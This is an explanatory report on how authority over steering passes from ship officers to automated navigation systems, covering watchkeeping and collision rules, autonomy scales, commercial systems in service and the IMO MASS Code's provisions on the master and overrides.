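# Decision Support and Full Automation at Sea: Who Holds Authority When a System Controls the Ship Continuously

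## How a ship is steered and watched, by people and by machines

Ship automation ranges from an autopilot that holds a compass heading to a system that steers around other traffic on its own. Much of it is decision support, in which a system detects, warns or recommends, and a person decides and acts. Under continuous automated control, a system chooses and carries out changes of course and speed without a person approving each one. Ships have used autopilots for about a century, but systems that avoid collisions by themselves are far newer. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted a safety code for ships that use them, with effect from 1 July, according to IMO's *Autonomous Shipping (MASS)*.

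Under the IMO's non-mandatory *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation. A person can therefore be responsible for the ship while a machine has operational authority, the practical power to determine what the ship does next. On a conventional bridge, the same person usually has both.

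### Who does what on the bridge

The master commands the ship and is responsible for its safe operation, but can't be on the bridge day and night. The crew therefore divides the day into watches, often of four hours, and during each one an officer of the watch navigates the ship on the master's behalf. IMO's *Standards regarding watchkeeping* are part of the STCW Convention, the international treaty on seafarers' training, certification and watchkeeping. Under these standards, the officer of the watch has primary responsibility at all times for safe navigation and for obeying the collision regulations. The officer must stay on the bridge until properly relieved. Even when the master is on the bridge, the officer remains responsible until the master expressly takes over and both understand that this has happened.

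A helmsman and a lookout may make up the rest of the team. The helmsman steers to the officer's orders. The lookout watches and listens, and must have no other duty that could interfere with that. Under IMO rules, a helmsman does not count as a lookout while steering, except on small ships with a clear all-round view from the wheel. With the autopilot engaged, there is often no helmsman. By day the officer may also be the only lookout, so in clear weather and open water the bridge team may be one person, with the autopilot steering. The officer must first judge this safe, taking into account the weather, visibility, traffic and nearby dangers, and must be able to summon help to the bridge immediately.

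Before taking over a watch, the relieving officer must check the ship's position, course and speed, the traffic, the compass errors and the state of the equipment. At night, the officer must also wait until his or her eyes have adjusted to the dark. If the ship is manoeuvring to avoid a hazard, the handover must wait until the manoeuvre is over. An automated system that hands back control because it has met a situation beyond its limits may do so during such a manoeuvre, when one officer would not be allowed to hand over to another.

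### What keeping a watch involves

The collision regulations, known as COLREG, apply to all vessels on the high seas and on connected waters that seagoing vessels can navigate. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times "by sight and hearing as well as by all available means", so as to fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision (US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, *Navigation Rules*, 2026). Radar is one of the available means, but it does not replace sight and hearing.

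Under Rule 7 the watch must then work out whether a risk of collision exists and, if in doubt, must assume that it does. The classic test needs only a compass. If an approaching ship's bearing (its compass direction from the observer) stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two ships are on course to reach the same spot at the same time. But a very large ship, a tow or any vessel at close range can be a danger even when its bearing is changing. The watch must also not make assumptions from scanty information, especially scanty radar information.

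Rule 8 governs action to avoid a collision. If circumstances allow, the action must be positive, taken in ample time and large enough for the other ship to notice by eye or on radar, which rules out a series of small course changes. The watch must keep checking that the action is working until the other vessel is past and clear. If the watch needs more time to assess the situation, the ship must slow down or stop.

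Much of this wording is qualitative, with no figure in minutes or miles for "ample time" or "good seamanship." An officer fills in the missing figures case by case from experience, while whoever programs a collision-avoidance system has to choose them in advance. Under Rule 2, immediate danger may also make it necessary to depart from the rules, and obeying them does not excuse neglecting a precaution that ordinary seamanship calls for.

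The officer on watch must also know when to call the master. IMO lists occasions including fog, worrying traffic, trouble holding the course, a landmark that fails to appear on time or appears unexpectedly, and, last on the list, any kind of doubt. If the ship's safety requires immediate action, the officer must still call the master but must not wait for the master before acting.

### From autopilot to autonomous navigation

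The simplest steering machine is the heading autopilot. It reads the ship's heading from a compass, compares it with the heading the officer has set, and moves the rudder to correct any difference. It receives no information about position, depth or traffic. In a cross-current, the ship can drift sideways off its intended track while the autopilot holds the set heading. The officer still has to choose the heading, notice the drift and avoid other ships.

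The watchkeeping standards reflect how little the autopilot does. The officer must check regularly that it is steering the correct course and must test manual steering at least once a watch. IMO also calls it "highly dangerous" to let a situation under automatic steering reach the point where an officer without assistance has to break off the lookout to take emergency action. National rules can go further. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Watchkeeping on passenger ships and cargo ships* (1999) requires a ship in fog, narrow waters or heavy traffic either to change to hand steering or to have a qualified crew member continuously monitor the automatic steering. The Massachusetts Maritime Academy's *STCW Table A-II/4* lists changing over between automatic and hand steering among the skills that a rating (a seafarer below officer rank) on a navigational watch has to learn.

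Track control also uses the ship's position. The officer plans a route on the electronic chart as a series of waypoints, and the system uses satellite positions to work out which heading will keep the ship on the line between them, correcting for wind and current. It can also make the turn at each waypoint. The system chooses headings only to follow the line the officer has drawn, and it will follow that line accurately even if it is badly drawn. Track control does not avoid traffic. The officer still has to do that, and to check that the system is receiving the correct position.

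A collision warning system monitors other vessels but does not steer the ship. The radar follows them from sweep to sweep, and many ships also broadcast their own position, course and speed by radio. The system uses these data to compute how near each vessel will come and when. If *r* is the other ship's position relative to one's own ship and *v* its relative velocity, the time to the closest point of approach is *t* = −(*r*·*v*)/|*v*|², and the distance at that moment is |*r* + *v**t*|. Two ships six nautical miles apart, heading straight for each other at 15 knots each, close at 30 knots and would meet in 12 minutes. The constant-bearing test in Rule 7 is the special case in which the predicted distance is zero. The predictions hold only while both ships keep their course and speed. An alarm sounds when the predicted distance and time both fall below limits the officer has set, and the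 officer decides how to respond.

Connecting a warning system to an autopilot can change how the autopilot is classified, even though its steering mechanism stays the same. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, distinguish "automatic" equipment, which can function without human control under specified conditions, from "autonomous" equipment, which its makers have designed and verified to run without human assistance under certain conditions. They consider an autopilot in waters with obstacles merely automatic, because somebody has to keep judging whether it is still safe. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator early enough, it is autonomous until the alert. They conclude that autonomy has no degrees. The distinction is useful for design, but it does not settle what the watch must do, because Rule 5 applies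 at all times, even when no alert sounds.

The next step up is a system that recommends a manoeuvre. Many radars have long had a trial function, in which the officer enters a possible turn and the display shows where it would lead. A recommending system generates possible changes of course and speed itself, tests them against the predicted movements of other ships and a programmed version of COLREG, and displays the one it ranks best. The officer can accept, alter or ignore the recommendation. It has no effect on the ship until the officer acts on it, so this is still decision support.

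The IMO's MASS Code defines an autonomous navigation system as one that can navigate the ship without human intervention under specified conditions. The Code divides navigation into four sub-functions (voyage planning, situational awareness, collision and grounding avoidance, and route execution and monitoring), and a ship may automate any or all of them. A system that does all four should continuously monitor the information needed for safe navigation, predict how the situation will develop, and alter course or speed in accordance with COLREG. The master still has to approve the voyage plan and any changes to it before the system can use them. The navigation chapter has no similar requirement for individual turns made to avoid collision or grounding. People must still have a means of overriding the system, which should be simple to operate, independent of the system and immediate in effect.

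Dynamic positioning keeps a ship in one place. Drilling, diving-support and offshore supply vessels use it where anchoring is impractical. The system takes in position, heading and wind, calculates the forces pushing the vessel away, and drives propellers and thrusters to cancel them, second by second. An operator sets the position and heading, chooses which position sensors to rely on, and judges when the weather is too bad to continue. Ships have used dynamic positioning since the 1960s, longer than any other system at sea in which a machine has continuous control while a person watches. Its incident records provide evidence about how much time that person has to intervene.

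### Four parts of a control action

The word "control" is too broad for comparing these machines. IMO's MASS Code defines a control action as acquiring information, analyzing it, making decisions, or implementing actions. These four parts closely resemble the stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, three human-factors researchers, described in 2000. The researchers argued that designers can automate each stage to a different extent, so a single figure for how automated a system is leaves out most of what matters. The table applies the four parts to choosing course and speed or, for dynamic positioning, thrust.

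| | Acquiring | Analysing | Deciding | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heading autopilot | Person | Person | Person | System steers, person sets speed |
| Track control | Person for traffic, system for position | Person for traffic, system for drift | Person, beforehand, in the route | System steers |
| Collision warning | Both | Both | Person | Person |
| Recommended manoeuvre | Both | Both | Person, with a proposal from the system | Person, or system after approval |
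| Autonomous navigation system | System | System | System, within the approved plan | System |
| Dynamic positioning | System | System | System, around a position that a person sets | System |

The answers depend on which action is meant. For the rudder angle, even a plain autopilot does all four parts: it reads the compass, finds the error, picks an angle and applies it. For the ship's course, it does only the last part, applying the course it is given. People who disagree about whether a device "decides" are often talking about different levels, one about the rudder and the other about the course.

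Because IMO's definition joins its four parts with "or", each part alone is a control action. The Code's "autonomous" covers any process or equipment designed and verified to determine control actions without human intervention. Read literally, that might include a radar that tracks targets unaided. The preamble rules out this reading, because it states that enhanced automation does not by itself make a ship a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS).

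The four parts help define three common expressions. A person is in the loop when the ship does not change course or speed until that person decides it should, however much help that person had beforehand. A person is on the loop when the system carries out all four parts while the person follows what it is doing and can step in. People are out of the loop when the system carries out all four parts and nobody is following what it does.

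People can be out of the loop either because the design gives nobody the task of watching or because an officer at the console has lost track of the traffic. Human-factors researchers usually mean the second, and Rødseth and Wennersberg cite it as a reason not to have one operator continuously monitor one ship on which nothing happens most of the time. An officer who is formally on the loop can therefore be out of it. In the Code, an "agent" is the party that performs or supervises a control action and may be a human or software, so an entry listing a function as supervised does not necessarily mean that a person is supervising it.

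### Degrees of autonomy and modes of operation

Before it wrote the Code, IMO reviewed how its existing treaties would apply to autonomous ships. For this regulatory scoping exercise, which it finished in 2021, it sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy:

- Degree 1: a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate and control it. Some operations may run automatically and at times without supervision, with seafarers ready to take control.
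- Degree 2: a remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board.
- Degree 3: a remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board.
- Degree 4: a fully autonomous ship, able to make decisions and take actions by itself.

The scale mixes how much the machine does with where the people are. Rødseth and Wennersberg object that location has no place in a definition of autonomy, since it affects only how long an operator may need to respond. A worse problem for questions of authority is that the most important change in who decides can happen within a single degree. Degree 1 can include both a ship whose only aids are an autopilot and a radar alarm and a ship that steers itself past other traffic for hours while an officer watches from the bridge.

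IMO did not design the degrees for sorting ships in service. Shortly before the Code's adoption, Crossley (2026) reported in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, a note for clients of the marine insurer West P&I, that forms had begun to include a question about a vessel's "degree of autonomy", which was confusing the operators of ordinary ships. Read in isolation, Degree 1 seems to describe much of the world fleet. He advises operators of conventional, fully crewed ships to answer "Not applicable", because what matters is whether automation reduces, replaces or relocates human control. Other bodies have their own scales, and the level numbers do not correspond from one scale to another. Rødseth and Wennersberg count seven levels at Lloyd's Register, five at DNV and six at the commission that regulates shipping on the Rhine.

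In 2021 IMO still envisaged a code "suitable for all four degrees of autonomy", but the adopted Code is not built on those degrees. They appear nowhere in it, including the definitions in chapter 4, the appendix and the two annexes. The nearest thing is the definition of a MASS as a ship that can operate independently of human interaction "to a varying degree".

IMO instead uses the mode of operation, which describes whether a ship's functions are autonomous or remotely operated, and whether there are persons on board. A ship can change mode during a voyage, and the record attached to its safety certificate has a table for each phase, with columns for who or what performs each function, who or what supervises it, and where. For the open sea, the record might assign collision avoidance to software supervised by an officer on the bridge, and for the harbour approach, to the officer alone.

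## How decisions pass from the officer to the system

Two ships can carry the same cameras, radar and collision-avoidance software and still differ in who decides when to turn. That depends on what the software is allowed to do after it calculates a manoeuvre, from showing it on a screen to carrying it out without an instruction from the officer.

### One crossing encounter, four arrangements

A ship is heading north at 15 knots in open water. Six nautical miles away, 45 degrees off its starboard bow, another ship is heading west at the same speed, and its bearing isn't changing. The gap is closing at about 21 knots, so the two will meet in 17 minutes. Under Rule 15 of COLREG, the northbound ship must keep out of the way because the other is on its starboard side, and it must avoid crossing ahead if it can. It would usually make a bold turn to starboard and pass behind the other ship. If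 it turns 40 degrees at once and the other ship holds its course and speed, they will pass about two miles apart. Each minute of delay reduces that distance by roughly an eighth of a mile.

Suppose a system on the northbound ship has detected the other vessel and worked out the same 40-degree turn. If the system only advises, it displays the turn and the officer decides whether to set the new heading on the autopilot. If it acts on approval, the officer presses a button to accept the turn and the system does the steering. If the officer has a veto, the system announces that it will turn in two minutes unless he or she cancels. If the system acts and informs, it turns the ship and reports what it has done. The officer can still override it, but the ship is already turning, and he or she has to work out an alternative from a heading the system chose.

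| Arrangement | Who decides on the turn | What the officer must do to change the outcome | What the ship does if the officer does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Officer, with a recommendation | Set a new heading | Holds its course towards the collision |
| Approval | Officer, by accepting a prepared turn | Accept the turn, or steer another course | Holds its course towards the collision |
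| Veto | System, unless the officer objects in time | Cancel within two minutes | Turns |
| Act and inform | System | Override a turn already under way and choose another course | Turns, and reports the turn |

When a system that needed the officer's approval is changed to act unless the officer vetoes it, an officer who doesn't respond allows the turn instead of preventing it. The sensors, the calculation and the proposed turn can all stay the same. Under a veto, the ship makes the same turn whether the officer has studied the traffic and agrees or hasn't looked up, and nobody could tell afterwards from the ship's track which had happened.

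The arrangement also affects which mistakes get through. Under advice or approval, the danger of an inattentive officer is that a necessary turn doesn't happen, but once the ship turns by default, the danger is that a wrong turn goes ahead. Suppose the system has missed a small wooden fishing boat to starboard that has a weak radar echo and no transmitter. An officer who looks out of the window before approving the turn will see the boat and refuse. With a veto, the officer has two minutes to see it, and with a system that acts and informs, the ship is already turning towards it. If the system has missed the crossing ship itself, the ship holds its course under all four arrangements until the officer notices.

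A veto may still be safer than an approval requirement. Suppose officers fail to respond to 2 percent of prompts, and the system proposes a dangerous turn in 1 percent of encounters. Requiring approval then leaves the ship in danger in 2 percent of encounters. Under a veto, the figure is only 0.5 percent, even if officers miss half of the dangerous turns. These numbers are invented, and they leave out unnecessary turns and ships the system fails to detect. But for the same reason, a tired officer alone at four in the morning might be safer with a machine that turns by default, provided it is rarely wrong.

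The veto also delays the turn. Waiting two minutes for an objection reduces the passing distance by about a quarter of a mile, and giving the officer longer means turning later still, unless the system detects the other ship earlier. If the other vessel comes from port, Rule 17 at first requires the northbound ship to keep its course and speed. If the system mistakenly proposes a turn at that stage and the officer does not respond, the ship obeys the rule when the turn needs the officer's approval, but breaks it when the turn goes ahead unless the officer objects.

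In a white paper on vessel automation, the shipbuilder Damen observes that many products on the market follow only an overall route. When they meet an obstacle, they stop the vessel and hold position instead of planning a way round it. That may suit a small harbour ferry, but a large cargo ship needs a long distance to stop.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out a finer scale in 1978 for people operating undersea equipment from a distance. At level 1, the person makes the decision alone. The computer offers options at level 2, suggests one at level 3, and at level 4 selects one that the person may or may not carry out. It acts with the person's approval at level 5, gives the person time to stop it at level 6, and acts and then reports at level 7. At level 8 it reports only when asked,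 at level 9 it reports only if it decides a report is worthwhile, and at level 10 it also decides whether to do the job.

Advice on the crossing covers levels 2 to 4, approval is level 5, veto is level 6, and acting and then informing the officer is level 7. Rødseth and Wennersberg put the break between levels 6 and 7. They count an operator who can only veto a proposed action as still in control, and so would not call the system autonomous. If the test is whether the system acts when the officer stays silent, the break comes between levels 5 and 6. Which is right depends on the officer, because a veto is a real decision only if the officer is following the traffic and has time to cancel. Otherwise the system has already decided, and operational authority has passed to it without anyone handing it over.

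A common objection to all such scales is that they oversimplify, because authority differs between functions and between parts of a voyage. Ships now entering service show these differences. NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program Solving Social Issues by Developing World-leading Technologies* (2026) describes the equipment that the Japanese shipping company chose for a car carrier due for completion in March 2026. One system plans and carries out manoeuvres to avoid collision and grounding, under the crew's supervision. Another uses wave measurements from a dedicated radar to propose a course and speed that will reduce rolling and pitching, and leaves the choice to the navigator. Because the first system can change the ship's course and the second can only recommend a change, no single level of automation describes the ship as a whole or even its steering.

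The MASS Code divides authority in a similar way, since the master has to approve the voyage plan but not each turn to avoid a collision. In Rødseth and Wennersberg's example, fire protection may have to work by itself for the whole voyage, while navigation can do so only under some conditions. They prefer to describe what the operator is doing, and cite an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) technical specification with four "operator control modes": monitoring, strategic control, tactical control and direct control.

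Remote control complicates matters further. Damen counts three parties that may be able to control one vessel: the bridge, a remote operations centre and the navigation system on board. It argues that designers must settle who has control at any moment, how a party gains it, and who takes over after a failure or a dispute. A scale that runs from one person to one computer can't be used to settle the last of these.

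So the objection is a good reason not to give a whole ship a number. It is much weaker against the four arrangements if they describe a single decision in a single part of the voyage, such as a turn to avoid traffic in open water, because it is always possible to say what the ship will do in that case if nobody does anything.

### Systems in service

Orca AI's watchkeeping aid can't change the ship's course. Its SeaPod uses day and thermal cameras above the bridge to identify and classify vessels and other objects and estimate their distance, according to Computer Weekly's *Lloyds Register evaluates AI-based nautical navigation*. It is meant to catch close or faint targets that radar may miss. Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, assessed it on a container ship's 828-mile voyage from southern Italy to Malta by way of Montenegro. The assessor on board was favourable, though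 Computer Weekly gives no detection rates. Orca AI's co-founder claims that more than 1,200 vessels use the company's technology. Torsten Pedersen's account in The Maritime Executive's *AI Navigation's Advocates Put a Premium on Human Skill* supports part of that figure. He describes taking the system from small trials to 100 ships at the container-ship owner Seaspan.

Wärtsilä, a Finnish marine equipment maker, goes further with Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring, which navigators have tried in simulators. The system extends the radar's trial function. According to Wärtsilä's *The evolving intelligence behind smart navigation*, greater processing power lets it try all possible manoeuvres and suggest the best one. The claim that it tries all of them is Wärtsilä's own, and which manoeuvre counts as best depends on what the programmers chose to measure.

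Makers don't always say whether an officer must approve each turn. The German company Anschütz says it validated its automatic collision avoidance system in more than 250 scenarios in waters such as the Kiel Fjord, and Maritime Professional's *Tech Talk* lists "confirmation" among the functions the company tested. That may mean a person confirms the manoeuvre, but it could also mean a check within the software.

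Avikus, a subsidiary of the South Korean shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, is harder still to classify. Its assistance product, HiNAS Navigation, shows the crew surrounding traffic and leaves the steering to them. HiNAS Control can itself change both heading and engine speed through its connections to the autopilot and the bridge controls, according to PortNews' *Hong Kong shipowner Cido picks autonomous navigation for 20 China-built car carriers*. In January, Avikus (2026) claimed that the system "navigates without crew intervention". In a July announcement, Avikus (2026) called the same product a "navigation support system" that assists crews. Avikus does not say in either announcement whether the officer can cancel a turn before it begins, so it is unclear whether the product works by approval, by veto, or by acting and then informing the officer.

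Avikus's sales total for HiNAS Control appears to include systems that were still to be installed. The company claims to have supplied more than 100 units as retrofits to large commercial ships, but it credits a new contract for 40 ships of the South Korean carrier HMM with taking it past that mark. Another 14 ships of Korea Marine Transport have the system or have it on order, and the 20 car carriers that PortNews describes are due for delivery from 2027. These large-scale sales have come before an assessment involving ClassNK, Japan's classification society. At the Gastech trade fair in September 2026, ClassNK agreed to help assess whether a gas carrier design with HiNAS Control could qualify for the society's autonomous navigation notation, an entry in a ship's class record.

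In Japan, inspection came first. All four current ships in MEGURI2040, a programme of the Nippon Foundation, a private grant-making body, had passed government inspection as autonomous vessels by March 2026, according to the foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026). They are the island ferry Olympia Dream Seto, the container ships Genbu and Mikage, and Hokuren Maru No. 2, which carries wheeled cargo on a 1,600-kilometre round trip through fog and fishing fleets. NYK, which plays a leading part in the programme, explains that inspection has two stages. A ship that passes the first is an "initial-stage autonomous ship", on which a person must be involved in every task of the navigation system. A ship that passes the second may operate with only its own crew on board, without the system's developers. The ferry passed the first stage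 in July 2025 and the second in December.

The Nippon Foundation calls these ships "Level 4", a term borrowed from the car industry, where it means driving without human intervention in specified areas and conditions. Its *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026) describes a 2022 trial in which a ship navigated autonomously for more than 18 hours between Hokkaido and Ibaraki. But a crew that is allowed to use a function may not use it on every trip. JST, Japan's science and technology agency, reports that the ferry rerouted itself around a ship ahead during a demonstration, and that its operator planned to make full use of the autonomous functions once the crew knew the system better.

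Accounts of the programme's aim differ. In August, The Nippon Foundation (2026) said the goal was to make half of Japan's coastal fleet "crewless" by 2040. Satoru Kuwahara, who directs the project, told NYK that the system was not meant for hands-off operation all year round. He said the bridge may be empty when conditions permit, but people stay on the ship and step in if traffic becomes heavy or the system becomes less stable.

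The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland has been in commercial service since 2022 on an 11-mile route that takes about an hour. According to Yara, the fertiliser company that owns it, the ship made its first fully autonomous voyage, under human supervision, in March 2023, but a year later three people were still on board to supervise it because of regulatory issues. Kongsberg's *the first electric autonomous ship ever* adds that the crew started at five and would fall to two once the technician moved ashore. The ship is also monitored from a remote operations centre in Horten. WorkBoat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports a trial in which the centre supervised three ships at once for the first time: Yara Birkeland and the electric cargo ships Marit and Therese. Marit was built to cross the Oslofjord with nobody on board, but in July 2026 it still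 had two people on board while awaiting final approval, according to Krogness in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*.

| System | What it may do without approval | People on board | Ships | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca AI SeaPod | Detect, classify and display | Full crew | More than 1,200 (maker's claim) | In commercial use |
| Wärtsilä Advanced Intelligent Manoeuvring | Suggest course and speed | Full crew | Not established | Offered by the maker |
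| Avikus HiNAS Navigation | Display traffic and hazards | Full crew | Not established | Offered by the maker |
| Avikus HiNAS Control | Adjust heading and engine speed; role of approval in avoidance turns unclear | Full crew | More than 100 retrofits (maker's claim, apparently including orders) | In commercial use, with further orders for delivery from 2027 |
| MEGURI2040 ships | Plan and carry out avoidance under crew supervision | Crew, without developers | 4, plus NYK's car carrier | All four certified and on commercial routes |
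| Yara Birkeland | Navigate its route under supervision | 3 at the last published count, 2 planned | 1 | In commercial service |

Far more ships still use systems that assist the officer than systems that steer. In every case where the system steers, people remain on board. The makers' level numbers are not useful for comparing systems, since Avikus calls HiNAS Control "Level 2" and the Japanese ships are "Level 4", although both can steer around traffic with a crew present.

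### Why owners give the system more to do

Damen lists three motives: using less fuel, avoiding human error, and needing fewer crew because skilled people are scarce or expensive. Saving fuel favours continuous control over advice, because much of the saving is likely to come from small, frequent adjustments of speed and heading that no officer would want to approve one at a time. Avikus claims a saving of up to 15 percent on a trial voyage of 9,334 kilometres, but this is the maker's best figure from one voyage, and weather, loading and the speed chosen for comparison can all affect it. The American classification society ABS (2025) has certified the framework Avikus developed for verifying savings, but that certification does not endorse the 15 percent figure.

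Crew numbers have a more direct effect on authority. Kuwahara gives the example of a Japanese coastal cargo ship of 749 gross tons or more, which normally has six watchkeepers working in pairs over three shifts. If the system replaces one person in each pair, three are enough. The chief engineer could move to a shore centre, and officers with an entry-level licence might run ships that now require a higher one. He presents these changes as a way to reduce workload, and the president of the All Japan Seamen's Union has welcomed the technology for the same reason. But an owner could use the system either to give six people lighter work or to give three people the same work as before. With only three, the officer on watch has no colleague to notice a missed prompt, so the ship's default becomes more important.

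The shortage of officers behind these plans is real, although its size is uncertain. Krogness cites a 2021 industry estimate that shipping would be about 89,000 officers short by 2026. Fewer officers are needed if one shore crew can watch several ships, but that works only if the ships don't constantly need the crew's approval. ABS (2026) announced that Avikus is also taking part in a study of leaving the bridge of a Polaris Shipping ore carrier unattended on the open ocean.

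The safety arguments for automation are fatigue and collision risk. Kuwahara, a former seafarer, notes that a lookout can see little at night and that eyesight and concentration decline with age. NYK adds that larger ships, heavier traffic and more complicated equipment have increased navigators' workload. These are good reasons to give officers help, and a machine that doesn't tire has an advantage on a long night watch.

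Both NYK and the Nippon Foundation also cite the figure that human error causes about 80 percent of marine accidents. This is weaker evidence than it seems because it leaves out the accidents that people prevented, including any that an officer prevented by correcting a machine. The figure also does not show how many of the errors an automated system would have avoided, or how many new ones it would add.

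### The case for stopping at assistance

Some sellers and buyers of these systems want them only to help the officer. Yarden Gross, Orca AI's chief executive, told The Maritime Executive that the technology was not coming to replace seafarers and that "the human in the loop is always going to be there". Pedersen, who now runs ship management for the French container line CMA CGM's own fleet, doesn't expect to see unmanned ships in his lifetime, except in trials, because nobody will want a ship stuck in the Pacific with no one on board. He argues that the technology brings no benefit without able and motivated officers. Both men present it as a way to make good officers better.

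Gross sells a product that only assists, so his view suits his business, but his company's co-founder and chief technology officer told Computer Weekly that trials like the one with Lloyd's Register were part of a "journey towards autonomous shipping". Accurate Industrial Controls, an Indian company, openly sells assistance as a first step towards autonomy. It offers an alert-only aid for workboats and yachts and promises that "the decision and the helm stay with the people on board", according to The Maritime Executive's *Accurate Launches 'Wheelhouse Co-Navigator' to Test Autonomy from Bridge* (2026). The aid uses the same technology as the company's autonomous boats, and the company suggests that customers consider more advanced autonomy once they have gained confidence.

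Seafarers have less to gain from either product. Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology analysed written answers from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. Teknisk Ukeblad summarises the analysis in *12 grunner til at sjøfolk har lav tillit til selvkjørende skip* ("12 reasons why seafarers have low trust in self-driving ships"). The respondents wanted people to stay on board and be able to take manual control, and some warned against using automation as an excuse to cut crews. One did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of more than four metres if it failed to keep a bad-weather route as a human crew would. Because the answers were open-ended, they don't measure how common each worry is.

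Much of this opposition is to unmanned ships, and an owner could accept those objections and still let the system steer a crewed one. Even with a full crew and a working override, the system can turn the ship at every encounter and notify the officer afterwards. Pedersen's objection to a ship stranded in the Pacific applies only to unmanned ships. Gross's promise of a human in the loop, taken literally, would also rule out crewed ships on which the officer has only a veto.

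## Who is in charge under the rules

Someone has to answer for a ship however its software works, even if the manufacturer leaves it unclear whether an officer approves each turn. Under the MASS Code, that person is a human master in every mode of operation. The Code is less definite about who decides what the ship does from minute to minute. It doesn't cover most crewed ships, which follow older rules.

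### Which ships the Code covers

IMO wrote the Code for cargo ships that come under chapter I of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, which are generally those of at least 500 gross tons on international voyages. The Code does not cover passenger ships, warships, high-speed cargo craft or government ships on non-commercial service. IMO also invites governments to apply it to smaller autonomous ships as far as practicable.

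The Code does not cover several ships that already steer themselves, including Yara Birkeland and the four current MEGURI2040 ships, because they sail on domestic routes. Norway and Japan can use the Code as a model for these ships, but national rules determine what the ships may do.

To count as a MASS, a cargo ship on international voyages must also have systems that enable autonomous or remote operation, and its administration (the maritime authority of its flag state) must consider the other applicable rules impracticable or insufficient. IMO gives no test for that judgment, so one flag state could treat a ship as a MASS while another treats an identical ship with the same collision-avoidance system as conventional. A full crew doesn't exempt a ship, because the Code covers individual autonomous functions even where people on board handle the rest.

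The Code is non-mandatory, and its provisions use "should" throughout. They bind an owner only if the administration makes them a condition of the ship's certificate. Once an administration applies the Code, the provisions on human oversight in Part II always apply. The administration can agree to waive chapters in Part III, including the one on navigation, depending on the ship's purpose and which functions are automated.

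### What the master and crew must be able to do

Under the main provisions on human control, in Section 8.7, the people responsible for managing the ship's operations should be able to understand the system's outputs, supervise the system, verify the decisions it initiates "as appropriate", and intervene or override if required. They should always be able and prepared to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task. To do this, they should have ample time and enough information to establish situational awareness, which means perceiving what is around the ship, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. The master should have the means to intervene when necessary.

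Section 10.7 requires software to support these abilities. Operators must have accurate and timely information, and indicators that let them check at any time whether the system is performing properly. They must be able to take over, or adjust what the system is doing, in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption. Section 16.5 requires a way to override the navigation system from any place where a person can control navigation. IMO does not specify who may use the override, but the override would be of little use if the officer of the watch needed the master's permission first.

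An override is a technical means of taking control, whereas the master's "overriding authority" in section 11.2.3.5 is the authority to make whatever decisions safety and pollution prevention require, even against the company's wishes. This authority comes from existing safety management rules. SOLAS also forbids owners and charterers to stop a master from carrying out such a decision. Under the MASS Code, the company is to consider how its safety management system will maintain this principle.

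The principle is about authority over people, and applying it to software takes some interpretation. Suppose a company sets its ships' systems to pass other vessels at least one mile away, and a master wants two miles in poor visibility. The master's overriding authority should settle the disagreement. But unless the bridge has a control for changing the distance, the master can enforce the decision only by overriding the system and having an officer steer.

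IMO also left open how far a master can delegate. At the May 2026 session, the committee agreed that the Code needed no separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks and duties "at this stage", according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The master must approve changes to the voyage plan, so an officer who wants to reroute around a storm at three in the morning would presumably have to wake the master. The Code does not settle whether standing orders could let the officer approve the change instead.

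### Command on board and ashore

Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be responsible for the ship at any time. The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre, but should be on board if there are crew or other people on the ship. A ship that steers itself across an ocean while an officer watches from the bridge must therefore still have its master on board.

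The words "crew or persons" are hard to apply to a ship that normally sails with no one on board. Read literally, they cover a technician who boards to repair a pump and shipwreck survivors the ship has picked up. Yet the Code's chapter on search and rescue provides for survivors on board to communicate with a remote operations centre, which suggests that the master doesn't have to be on board with them. IMO doesn't reconcile the two provisions.

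Before a master takes command at a remote operations centre, there must be enough time and suitable procedures for that master to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship. Nothing comparable happens when the officer switches on an autonomous navigation system. The master remains responsible, so there is no formal transfer, although the system may now be making the decisions.

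The Code limits each ship to one responsible master at a time, but sets no limit on how many ships one master may be responsible for. In one of its examples, a centre's operators have approval to control one ship, and if the centre adds a second, the administration may need to review the assumptions behind that approval.

International law also limits how far IMO could go in removing the master. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, Leite Neves da Luz cites Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires every ship to be in the charge of an appropriately qualified master and officers. He reads the article as requiring the flag state to exercise effective control over the ship, but not as requiring the master and officers to be on the bridge. Article 98 adds a duty to help people in danger at sea. A master ashore can send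 an uncrewed ship towards survivors, but can fulfil the duty only if the survivors can use its rescue equipment without a crew's help.

### Approving the route but not the turn

Section 16.4.1 gives the master the power to approve the voyage plan and any change to it, and requires the master to verify that the plan is correct. If the system drew up the plan itself, it must present the plan in a form that lets the master verify it.

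Section 16.4.3 covers avoiding collisions, groundings and allisions (striking a fixed object). It requires a means of taking action in accordance with COLREG. Decisions to alter course or speed should be timely and within safe operating limits. The action should be based on an assessment of the risk and should not create another intolerable danger. The section does not mention the master or require anyone's approval.

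Under the next paragraph, 16.4.4, the system should follow the planned route within predefined deviation limits and alert the master if circumstances require a deviation from the plan. Being alerted does not give the master the decision on whether to deviate.

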